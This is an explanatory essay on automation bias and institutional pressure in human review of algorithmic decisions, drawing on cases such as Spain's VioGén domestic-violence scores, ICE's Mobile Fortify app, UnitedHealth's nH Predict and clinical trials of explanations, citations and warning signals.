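The boundaries between levels depend partly on budget. When the designers set them for an earlier version, one criterion was that the number of women at each level should suit the resources available to protect them.

Officers can raise a score they think is too low, but nobody can lower it. Since 2019 the software has also run a second calculation of the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the level automatically.

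### Where the 95% comes from

Officers reportedly leave the VioGén score unchanged in about 95% of cases. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) also credits a 2014 study. The developers tested the fourth version of the form on cases from late 2015, so the 2014 study must describe an earlier version. Officials gave the Times the same figure in 2024, but the newspaper does not say what period it covers, so it may be a new count or the old one repeated.

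As with the triage nurses in Taiwan, a high rate of agreement does not by itself show automation bias. Officers have to keep a score even when they think it is too high. An officer who is worried about a woman may also answer the form's questions in a way that produces a higher score, and then have no need to correct it.

How often judges agree with a risk assessment can reveal little about how much it influences them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that judges in an American trial who received an assessment before deciding on bail followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early data from the trial showing that judges released people without requiring cash in 74% of cases with the assessment and 75% without it.

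VioGén has had no such trial, but a rough calculation suggests that officers raise too few scores to catch most of the errors. The Interior Ministry says that about 8% of women scored negligible and 14% of those scored low report being harmed again. These two levels made up 83% of active cases in 2024, so about 7% to 12% of all the women were scored negligible or low and reported being harmed again. Officers who raised 5% of scores would miss many of these women even if they always picked the right cases. The figures come from different years, and no officer could identify every such woman in advance.

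### Women killed after low scores

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. A court released her husband the next day. She got a restraining order within days, but he ignored it. Her brother-in-law says he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the beating, her husband stabbed her to death.

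Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview, but the police could have found better evidence elsewhere. Neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both told the Times that the police never interviewed them. This may not have been automation bias, because officers complete the form before they see a score. If they skipped the neighbours at that stage, the score was bad because they had investigated too little. It was automation bias if they then asked no further questions because the score was low.

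A score can also affect the next official who sees it, as it did in Stefany González Escarraman's case. In 2016, near Seville, her husband punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

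In 2018, a judge in Castellón relied on a risk score for a decision it was not designed to inform. A woman whom Catanzaro calls Itziar P. had recorded her husband saying that they would all end up dead. VioGén rated the risk of further violence against her as low, and the judge cited that rating among the reasons for refusing to bar him from seeing their two daughters. Seven months later he killed both girls. Her lawyer says that VioGén's form did not properly cover danger to children until after this case.

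Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a partner or former partner after a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not disclose their scores, but the Times found scores for 98 of the women in judicial reports, and 55 of them (56%) had been rated negligible or low risk. Most women in the system have those ratings. From 2015 to 2021, only 6% to 13% of active cases were rated medium risk or above, yet women at those levels made up 44% of the 98 killed. The score therefore seems to help identify who is in danger, and the extra protection given at the higher levels may have prevented other deaths there.

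An earlier count suggests the system performed worse. According to a leaked judicial document cited by Catanzaro, of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had a low or non-specific risk rating. That is 93%, almost exactly the share of all active cases in the two lowest levels a year later. On those figures, the women who died had been rated no higher than women in active cases generally, though 15 cases are too few to be conclusive.

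The ministry replied to the Times that homicide is hard to predict because it is so rare. About 0.03% of the women in the system have been killed. It also objected that some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Both objections are fair, but the ministry holds the records that would show how much they matter. The ministry said it is an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence, and government figures show that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to 15%. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of that fall is due to the software.

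### What the 2025 revision changed

The Spanish government announced an overhaul in January 2025. Officials described it as long planned, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), another Times reprint. The new software, VioGén-2, had been running since October 2024, and the accompanying police procedure took effect in mid-2025, as Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy noted in *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025).

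The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the part of the Interior Ministry responsible for policing, sets out the procedure in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The instruction abolishes the negligible risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. One stated reason is that women who were told no risk had been found were sometimes seriously attacked afterwards. When managing cases, police split the low level in two, depending on whether a court order is in force.

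Renaming the lowest level does not by itself give anyone more protection, although it may make an officer or a judge less ready to dismiss a case. Other rules deal with the quality of the information:

- Officers must try to check the woman's account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the attacker's own account, and keep "don't know" answers to a minimum.
- They can redo the form as they learn more, for up to 72 hours, before the final version goes to the court.
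- They must tell the woman her level and the main indicators behind it, which gives her a chance to point out what is missing.

Officers still cannot lower the score, but they can raise it and should do so when they see signs of danger that the form does not cover. The ban on lowering it protects women from an officer who wrongly thinks they are exaggerating, at least once the form is complete. Under the new procedure, the duty to consult other sources would probably have helped Hemid more than the power to raise the score, because officers would have needed to learn what her neighbours knew before they saw a reason to raise it.

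### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues had a rare chance to study what officials do when a score is wrong. Since August 2016, staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether a call needs an investigation. The score estimates the chance that a child will be the subject of another call or be removed from home. If the estimated risk of removal reaches 18, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

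For some time a fault fed the software zeros in place of parts of a family's history. The researchers later recalculated each score with the right data and compared it with the one on the worker's screen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. They did not. These are the results for families with a displayed score of 11 to 15:

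| Displayed score | Calls investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column matters because the recalculated score is only a prediction. Social workers who visited the families also found more need among those whose scores had been too low, which suggests that the hotline staff had chosen well.

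Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. When the displayed score was lower, they investigated families about equally often whether the score was correct or too high. Some of the wrongly marked calls they investigated may have warranted it anyway, since a correct score of 17 still indicates substantial risk.

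The staff did take some account of the score. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. Among families whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff may not have noticed the errors. They heard the call and could open the county's records on the family, which correctly showed its past contact with child welfare even when the software had counted it as zero. They had also done the job without a score before 2016. If they judged each case from the call and the records, and gave the score only some weight, they would have produced the same pattern without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the data behind each score might have helped staff discover the fault, but might also have led them to trust that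 summary and stop opening the records.

Spanish officers have less of this protection. They learn much of what they know about a woman from the same interview that supplies the form's answers, so if she is too frightened to mention a threat, both the officer and the software will miss it. Hotline workers who joined after 2016 may also have less protection, because they never learned to work without a score. The study ended in December 2017, too early to test this.

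### Advice that matches what officials already think

Hotline staff seem to have trusted their own judgement over the score, and it was often good. The same habit does harm when the judgement is wrong. Selective adherence means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report experiments from the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert when other information gave reason to doubt it. The second, with 904 participants, repeated that result. It also found that participants followed advice more often when it fitted a negative stereotype about a group, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert.

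The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no effect of stereotypes. The researchers suggest that officials were on their guard after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. That explanation is reasonable but untested, and civil servants may instead differ from the public. The experiments are therefore evidence that selective adherence exists, but not that civil servants are generally prone to it.

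In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed serving Dutch police officers a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. They varied whether its recommendation matched the officers' intuitive professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgement more than those that did not. The explanations did not affect their trust.

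Officers who stick to their own judgement will reject good advice along with bad, and nothing prompts them to question advice that repeats their own mistake. An invented example shows how hard this can be to notice. An officer and a system judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Each is right in 800, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 320 cases, and the officers always keep their first answer.

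The officer still makes the same 200 mistakes as before. The system had the right answer in 160 of those cases and the same wrong answer in the other 40. Even so, the record looks like vigilant review. The officer has overruled the system 320 times, and the system was wrong in 160 of those cases. The officer also scores 100% on Schemmer's measure of relative self-reliance, which therefore shows no sign of over-reliance.

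The 40 mistakes that the officer and the system share can make the officer worse than someone working alone. Suppose that without the system, the officer would have doubted half of them, looked again and found the error. If the system's matching recommendation removes that doubt, 20 people get a wrong decision they would otherwise have avoided. If the officer and the system share 120 mistakes, the number rises to 60.

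Shared errors are a particular danger with VioGén because the officer's answers go into the score. An officer who doubts that a husband's jealousy is extreme may leave that box unticked, then see a low score that appears to confirm the doubt. The officer and the system will agree on record, so anyone who judges human review by how often officials overrule the system will have no reason to check the case.

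## Rules, blame and workload that push people to comply

Nobody may lower a VioGén score, so a Spanish police officer who thinks one is too high has to keep it. That officer is obeying a rule rather than showing automation bias. The officer may have checked everything and disagree with the software completely, so the rule is at fault if the score is wrong.

Many organizations allow workers to disagree with the software but make it harder to do so, for example by requiring written reasons from triage nurses in Taiwan or a supervisor's approval at the Allegheny County hotline. An outsider cannot tell whether a worker complies to avoid trouble or because they trust the software.

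Better information about a system's errors, or an easier way to check for them, can help workers who trust the system too much, but not workers who know the advice is wrong and follow it to stay out of trouble. For them, the organization has to change a penalty, a target or a rule. Some safeguards can backfire, because workers who must justify overriding the advice but not following it have another reason to follow it.

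### How blame changes a decision

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who sees a recommendation and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The person and the organization agree on how bad each mistake is, but the person suffers an extra loss if they go against the recommendation and turn out to be wrong.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system recommends a biopsy for a spot on a patient's lung. The doctor can make the safe choice and order the biopsy, or take a risk by skipping it.

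- p is the chance of cancer, in the doctor's judgement, after considering the AI's advice and everything else.
- a is the harm of a needless biopsy.
- b is the harm of a missed cancer.
- d is the doctor's extra loss for missing a cancer after overriding the AI.

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, missing it would do harm b, and an unnecessary biopsy would do harm a. Skipping the biopsy is better for the patient if p × b is smaller than (1 − p) × a, or equivalently if p is below a ÷ (a + b). A doctor who also fears blame for a missed diagnosis, and gives that blame weight d, will skip the biopsy only if p is below a ÷ (a + b + d).

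Suppose a is 1, b is 9 and d is 9. The patient's interests put the threshold at 10%, but fear of blame lowers it to about 5%. The doctor studies the scan and puts the chance of cancer at 8%. For 100 patients like this one, the totals are:

| | Biopsy for all | Biopsy for none |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 92 needless biopsies | 8 missed cancers |
| Harm to patients | 92 × 1 = 92 | 8 × 9 = 72 |
| Loss to the doctor | 92 × 1 = 92 | 8 × 18 = 144 |

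The doctor is 92% sure that the patient does not have cancer and knows that skipping the biopsy would do less harm on average, but orders it anyway. If the AI instead advises against a biopsy and the doctor would lose an extra 1 for ordering a needless one, the threshold for ordering one rises from 10% to 18%, and the doctor will skip some biopsies that patients should have.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why the extra loss might exist. One is institutional consequences, such as an audit or a public backlash. The other is psychological, because people feel a loss more keenly when they compare it with what would have happened had they followed the advice. An organization that stops punishing overrides may therefore not remove all of the pressure. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a 2023 study by Albright, which isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that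 the recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

In the model, a doctor who is certain that the patient is healthy will always skip the biopsy, since there is no mistake to be blamed for. A harsher rule would penalize every override, right or wrong. If that penalty were greater than 1, the doctor would order biopsies even for patients known to be healthy. Workload can have this effect without a formal penalty. If accepting a recommendation takes five minutes and overriding it takes 20, a worker with a full queue gives up three other cases for each override.

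Blame can also discourage checking. Suppose a doctor first puts the chance of cancer at 12%, and an older scan could lower that estimate, but no lower than 6%. If the doctor's threshold for acting is 10%, the scan could change the decision and may be worth finding. If fear of blame lowers the threshold to 5%, the doctor would act whatever the scan showed and has no reason to look for it. Pressure from the organization then leads to the lack of verification that is typical of automation bias.

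McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving recommendations less often when people are reluctant to override them, and giving none when the system is unsure. A person who gets no recommendation has less information but can use their own knowledge without fear of contradicting the computer. These proposals come from theory and simple examples, not from trials with doctors or judges.

### What mock jurors blame radiologists for

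Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people really do blame a doctor more for an error made against a computer's advice. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 1,334 US adults acted as jurors and read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. These are the shares of jurors who sided with the patient:

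| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist more for overriding a correct AI finding than for missing the abnormality without AI. Blame fell only slightly when the AI missed the abnormality too, and the small drops in the second row could be due to chance. In some versions, jurors were told how often the AI made errors, which generally reduced the blame.

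The increase in blame is smaller than in the biopsy example. For cancer, the share siding with the patient rose by about a fifth, from 65.2% to 78.7%. If the doctor's whole loss from a missed cancer rose by the same proportion, the biopsy threshold would fall from 10% to 8.4%, and the doctor who put the chance of cancer at 8% would still skip the biopsy. However, doctors' decisions depend on how much they fear lawsuits, which may be more than these figures justify.

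The jurors read short summaries and did not hear experts or discuss the case. They judged only missed abnormalities, so the experiment does not show how much they would blame a radiologist for following a false alarm. If patients seldom sue over false alarms, legal pressure will mostly push radiologists to accept an AI's positive findings.

### The operator as a crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Designers, managers and software may all have contributed to the accident, but the operator is closest to it and the easiest to hold responsible.

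One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but that meant only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators got much of the blame, even though the panel didn't directly show the valve's position.

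Elish's argument rests on a few detailed histories, which show how blame can shift to operators but not how often it does. Some operators also deserve the blame. The officer in Toledo, for example, could have read the number on the truck before drawing his gun.

Bernstein's results suggest that operators are blamed heavily for an error even when the computer agreed with them, but more heavily when they overrode it. At least half of the jurors sided against a radiologist whose AI had missed the same abnormality, which fits Elish's account. Agreeing with the AI was still safer than contradicting it, as McLaughlin and Spiess assume, and this gives operators an extra reason to comply.

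### Evidence that could separate pressure from bias

Agreement alone cannot separate pressure from bias, but other evidence can help:

| Evidence | If the person trusted the system too much | If the organization pushed them to comply |
|---|---|---|
| What they believed at the time | The output was right | They had doubts, or their view made no difference |
| What happens when the penalty or target goes but the advice stays | Little change | More overrides |
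| What happens when they learn how often the system is wrong | More overrides of bad advice | Little change |
| Which recommendations they override | Those that look wrong, in either direction | Mostly those they can override without a penalty |
| What they did before seeing any output | Normal checks | Some checks already missing |

The most convincing test of whether pressure makes people comply would be to remove a penalty or target without changing the system, especially if the organization started with some randomly chosen offices. People's own accounts of what they believed are easier to get but less reliable, because someone accused of a mistake has reason to claim they were following orders. Pressure and too much trust in the system can also occur together, since people who expect to comply anyway may stop checking the system and miss its errors.

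### Mobile Fortify and the "definitive" match

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. The app draws on government databases containing more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026). Officers received instructions in a leaked email to use it on people whose identity they did not know, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*, that agents have used it more than 100,000 times. An immigration officer may decide within minutes whether to detain someone, whereas detectives working from a list of possible matches usually have time to look for other evidence.

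Common Dreams quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that ICE officials called an apparent match by the facial recognition app ICE uses a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen. Thompson is a critic of the app, and Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition* describes his bill to ban its use away from ports of entry.

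If Thompson's account is accurate, an officer who ignores a birth certificate may be relying more on the agency's permission than on the app. The permission doesn't require officers to ignore the document, but it protects an officer who wrongly detains a citizen because of a match, while one who releases someone despite a match may still be held responsible. This is the unequal blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A birth certificate has no photo, so an officer can reasonably doubt that it belongs to the person holding it, but that is a reason to check further, not to treat the match as final.

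The policy Thompson describes also conflicts with a 2023 directive from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. In a letter, the privacy group EPIC (2025) and other organizations quote the directive as barring facial recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement action, and ask DHS whether it is still in force. They add that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

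DHS says that the Mobile Fortify app does not violate constitutional rights, uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*. Vanderbilt Law School reports that the department has also cited "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on the use of data. These statements do not address whether an officer may trust a match over a birth certificate.

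On 30 October 2025, agents in Woodburn, Oregon, followed a van carrying farm workers, broke its windows and detained all seven people inside. An officer then scanned one woman's face with ICE's facial recognition app. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app returned two different names, both wrong. It attributes the testimony about the scan to a CBP official, while Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* attributes the account of an uncertain match to an ICE agent.

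The officer testified that the app's first match was a similar person but that she "wasn't sure if it was her or not", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The court noted that only fingerprints could have settled the woman's identity. The agents had detained her before the scan, so the app cannot have caused the initial detention. Despite the uncertain match, they sent her to a detention centre in Washington State, and she was released within days.

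Agents in the same operation also had doubts about Elite, an app that maps where people with some history in the immigration system may live. One agent testified that the app could show 100% for an address and still be wrong, according to El País' *El ICE usó cuotas de arrestos y tecnología de vigilancia en redadas* (2026). His team of nine to 12 officers had verbal orders to make eight arrests a day. Asked about the quota, he said he had made as many legal arrests as he could. In January 2025, senior officials told each ICE field office to make 75 arrests a day and said that managers would be "held accountable", according to a Washington Post report summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

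The Oregon evidence therefore points more towards institutional pressure than automation bias, because agents doubted their tools and had a target that rewarded arrests. The evidence does not prove that the target caused any particular arrest, since the agents may have wanted to make as many arrests as possible even without one. A comparison with teams that used the same apps but had no daily target would be more informative.

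In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably been making unlawful arrests in Oregon. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the preliminary injunction bars agents from making immigration arrests without a warrant unless they first have good reason to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before they can get one. The injunction does not ban either app, but it requires a judgement that neither app can make. The government appealed in April. Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons* reports that it later also appealed the decision to let the case proceed as a class action.

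A case in Minnesota is a clearer test because officers ignored evidence of citizenship before they had a scan. In December 2025, ICE officers chased and handcuffed Mubashir Hussen, a naturalized citizen, after he ran from them. He told them he was a citizen and testified that one replied, "That don't matter." The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) describes a man standing in front of their car and holding a copy of Hussen's passport card against the windshield. An officer said he had not seen anyone present the card, but the judge found that nobody in the car could have missed it.

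Hussen had refused a face scan in the car, and officers forced him to undergo one only after they reached their office. The judge did not name the app when describing the scan. Officers had already ignored the passport card by then, so the scan's result cannot explain why they did, and removing facial recognition would not have fixed that part of the problem. In March 2026, the judge found that the agencies had probably maintained unconstitutional policies, but denied an injunction because the operation had shrunk and the plaintiffs had not shown that they faced imminent harm.

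### nH Predict and the 1% target

In the nH Predict case, the alleged pressure is a numerical target tied to a program's forecast. The large US insurer UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to forecast how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Former patients and their heirs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the program in place of doctors' judgement to deny coverage.

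The allegation about targets comes from the health news outlet STAT, which reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day forecast, that is a margin of less than five hours. Staff had almost no room to disagree with the forecast if the goal applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average across many patients, they could allow one person a longer stay by shortening someone else's.

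Such a target would penalize a justified longer stay as much as an unjustified one. Training staff to spot bad forecasts would do little good, because they would miss the target whenever they corrected a forecast. The company would have to drop the target or judge staff by whether patients got the care they needed.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a company spokesperson called it a guide to help providers and families understand what care a patient may need, and said coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan. That could be true of the official procedure even if staff had a target for matching the tool's forecast. They could make every decision themselves and still follow the forecast because managers judged them by how closely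 they matched it.

The court has not decided who is right. Claims for breach of contract and bad faith survived because the plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March. The order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's services and nH Predict together, so the rise alone cannot show whether the forecast, a target or another policy change caused it.

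By August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not yet decided whether the lawsuit could cover all affected members. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question.

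The documents that the March order requires could help distinguish pressure to comply from automation bias. UnitedHealth must hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about these stays, going back to November 2017. The company says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records should cover periods with and without the program. If stays moved closer to the forecasts only when managers introduced a target, the target would be the likelier cause. Staff may instead have trusted the program if stays moved closer as soon as they saw the forecasts, with no reward for matching them.

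## Changing what the user sees and does: trials of safeguards

Changing the screen or the routine might help people who trust a system too much. A good safeguard makes them reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a warning leads doctors to avoid 20 of its 100 errors but also to reject 45 correct recommendations. The warning may do more harm than good, depending on how many of those 45 cases the doctors get right on their own. An average score doesn't show these two effects separately, and several of the trials report little else.

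### Explanations

A person who can see why a system reached its answer might notice when the reason is bad. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. They saw two cases without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the AI model was reasonably accurate. For the other three, it was deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for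 patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. These are the changes from that figure, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but the interval excludes a full recovery.

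The clues were easy to see. On the X-ray of one patient who did not have pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density indicates a patient's age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected people to notice. But a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced a model's answer, and a clinician has to know what that implies about the answer. The participants were also younger than average, and the web survey format may have encouraged them to rush.

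More recent results are no more favourable to visual explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas behind its prediction. The 0.8-point gain from highlighting could easily be due to chance.

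Written explanations are easier to read, which can help or mislead users. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Among lay people, a language model's explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI. If both figures are percentage points measured from the same baseline, the explanations help lay people on balance only when the AI is right at least 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

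### Displayed sources

A citation seems like a better safeguard than a heatmap because a doctor can read the passage and judge it. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows the guideline and textbook passages behind each answer. The 46 physicians in the study rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also abandoned 23 correct answers, but CORA had agreed with the original answer in six of those cases, so those six changes can't be attributed to it.

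How they responded to a disagreement depended heavily on whether they thought a passage backed CORA up:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row is alarming, but it is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

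The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated the passages more favorably. A plausible wrong answer would then produce the same pattern even if the citation had no effect. The study had no comparison group that saw the answers without citations, which would have helped to settle whether the citations mattered.

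Physicians also had reason to rely on an answer that seemed well supported. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a passage seemed to support its answer and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. In both groups, physicians would have scored higher by always switching to CORA's answer. The concern is the cases where CORA was wrong, because an apparent source may make those errors harder to catch.

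Physicians in the experiment also had to read and rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, whereas a doctor in a clinic may only notice that a citation exists. Chanda and colleagues propose that software should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same disease or drug. The idea is sensible but still needs a trial.

### Warning signals

If doctors knew which recommendations to doubt, they could concentrate on checking those. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians could consult or ignore the recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. All the physicians had trained in using AI, but such training had not been enough to prevent automation bias in the team's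 earlier trial.

Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a number and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour depended on how confident three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated themselves in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

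Physicians with the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is encouraging, although a gain at the low end of the interval would hardly matter in practice. If the result averages all six cases and the whole gain came from the three with errors, physicians improved by about 15 points on those three. But the result doesn't show how the lights affected physicians' responses to correct advice. Anything short of unanimous certainty turned a light orange, so some correct recommendations may have looked doubtful. The physicians also got the accuracy figure and the light together, and either could have produced the gain.

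The light itself could be wrong. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, is also the model that supplied the advice. It may readily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted but miss one of its own, and the other two models may miss some of the same mistakes. A green light would then falsely reassure a doctor, as the barcode scan did the nurse in San Francisco.

If doctors check only the recommendations that the light flags, and catch every error among them, the light helps only if it flags more errors than they would have caught without it. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which doctors working without the light would catch 40 and miss 60. With the light, they would miss 20 errors if it flagged 80, but 70 if it flagged only 30, which is worse than having no light. The trial used planted errors, so hospitals cannot learn from it how many natural errors the light would flag.

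People may also take no notice, as the Swedish ambulance dispatchers seem to have done with their tool's confidence marks.

### Answering before seeing the advice

People who write down their own answer before seeing advice have something to compare it with. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned sessions of clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Overall scores were about three points higher when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The trial was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

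On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than those who first committed to their own answer. Committing first may therefore have lowered scores. But the AI scored well by itself, and the clinicians' scores combine responses to its good and bad advice, so they mostly measure how well clinicians took good advice. When a system makes few mistakes, a routine meant to protect people from them will appear useless or slightly harmful.

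In Xu's experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement deferred to it more. Columbia DBMI reports that this was true even of physicians, especially when a language model's explanation came first. Whether more deference helps or harms depends on how reliable the system is, so a hospital that does not yet know how well a system performs on its own patients has more reason to make doctors give their own answer before seeing the system's.

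The routine adds little time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the clinician went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. But doctors should keep their first answer from the AI until it has produced its own. Diagnoses shown to Everett's system sometimes influenced its answers, even when it was instructed to disregard them.

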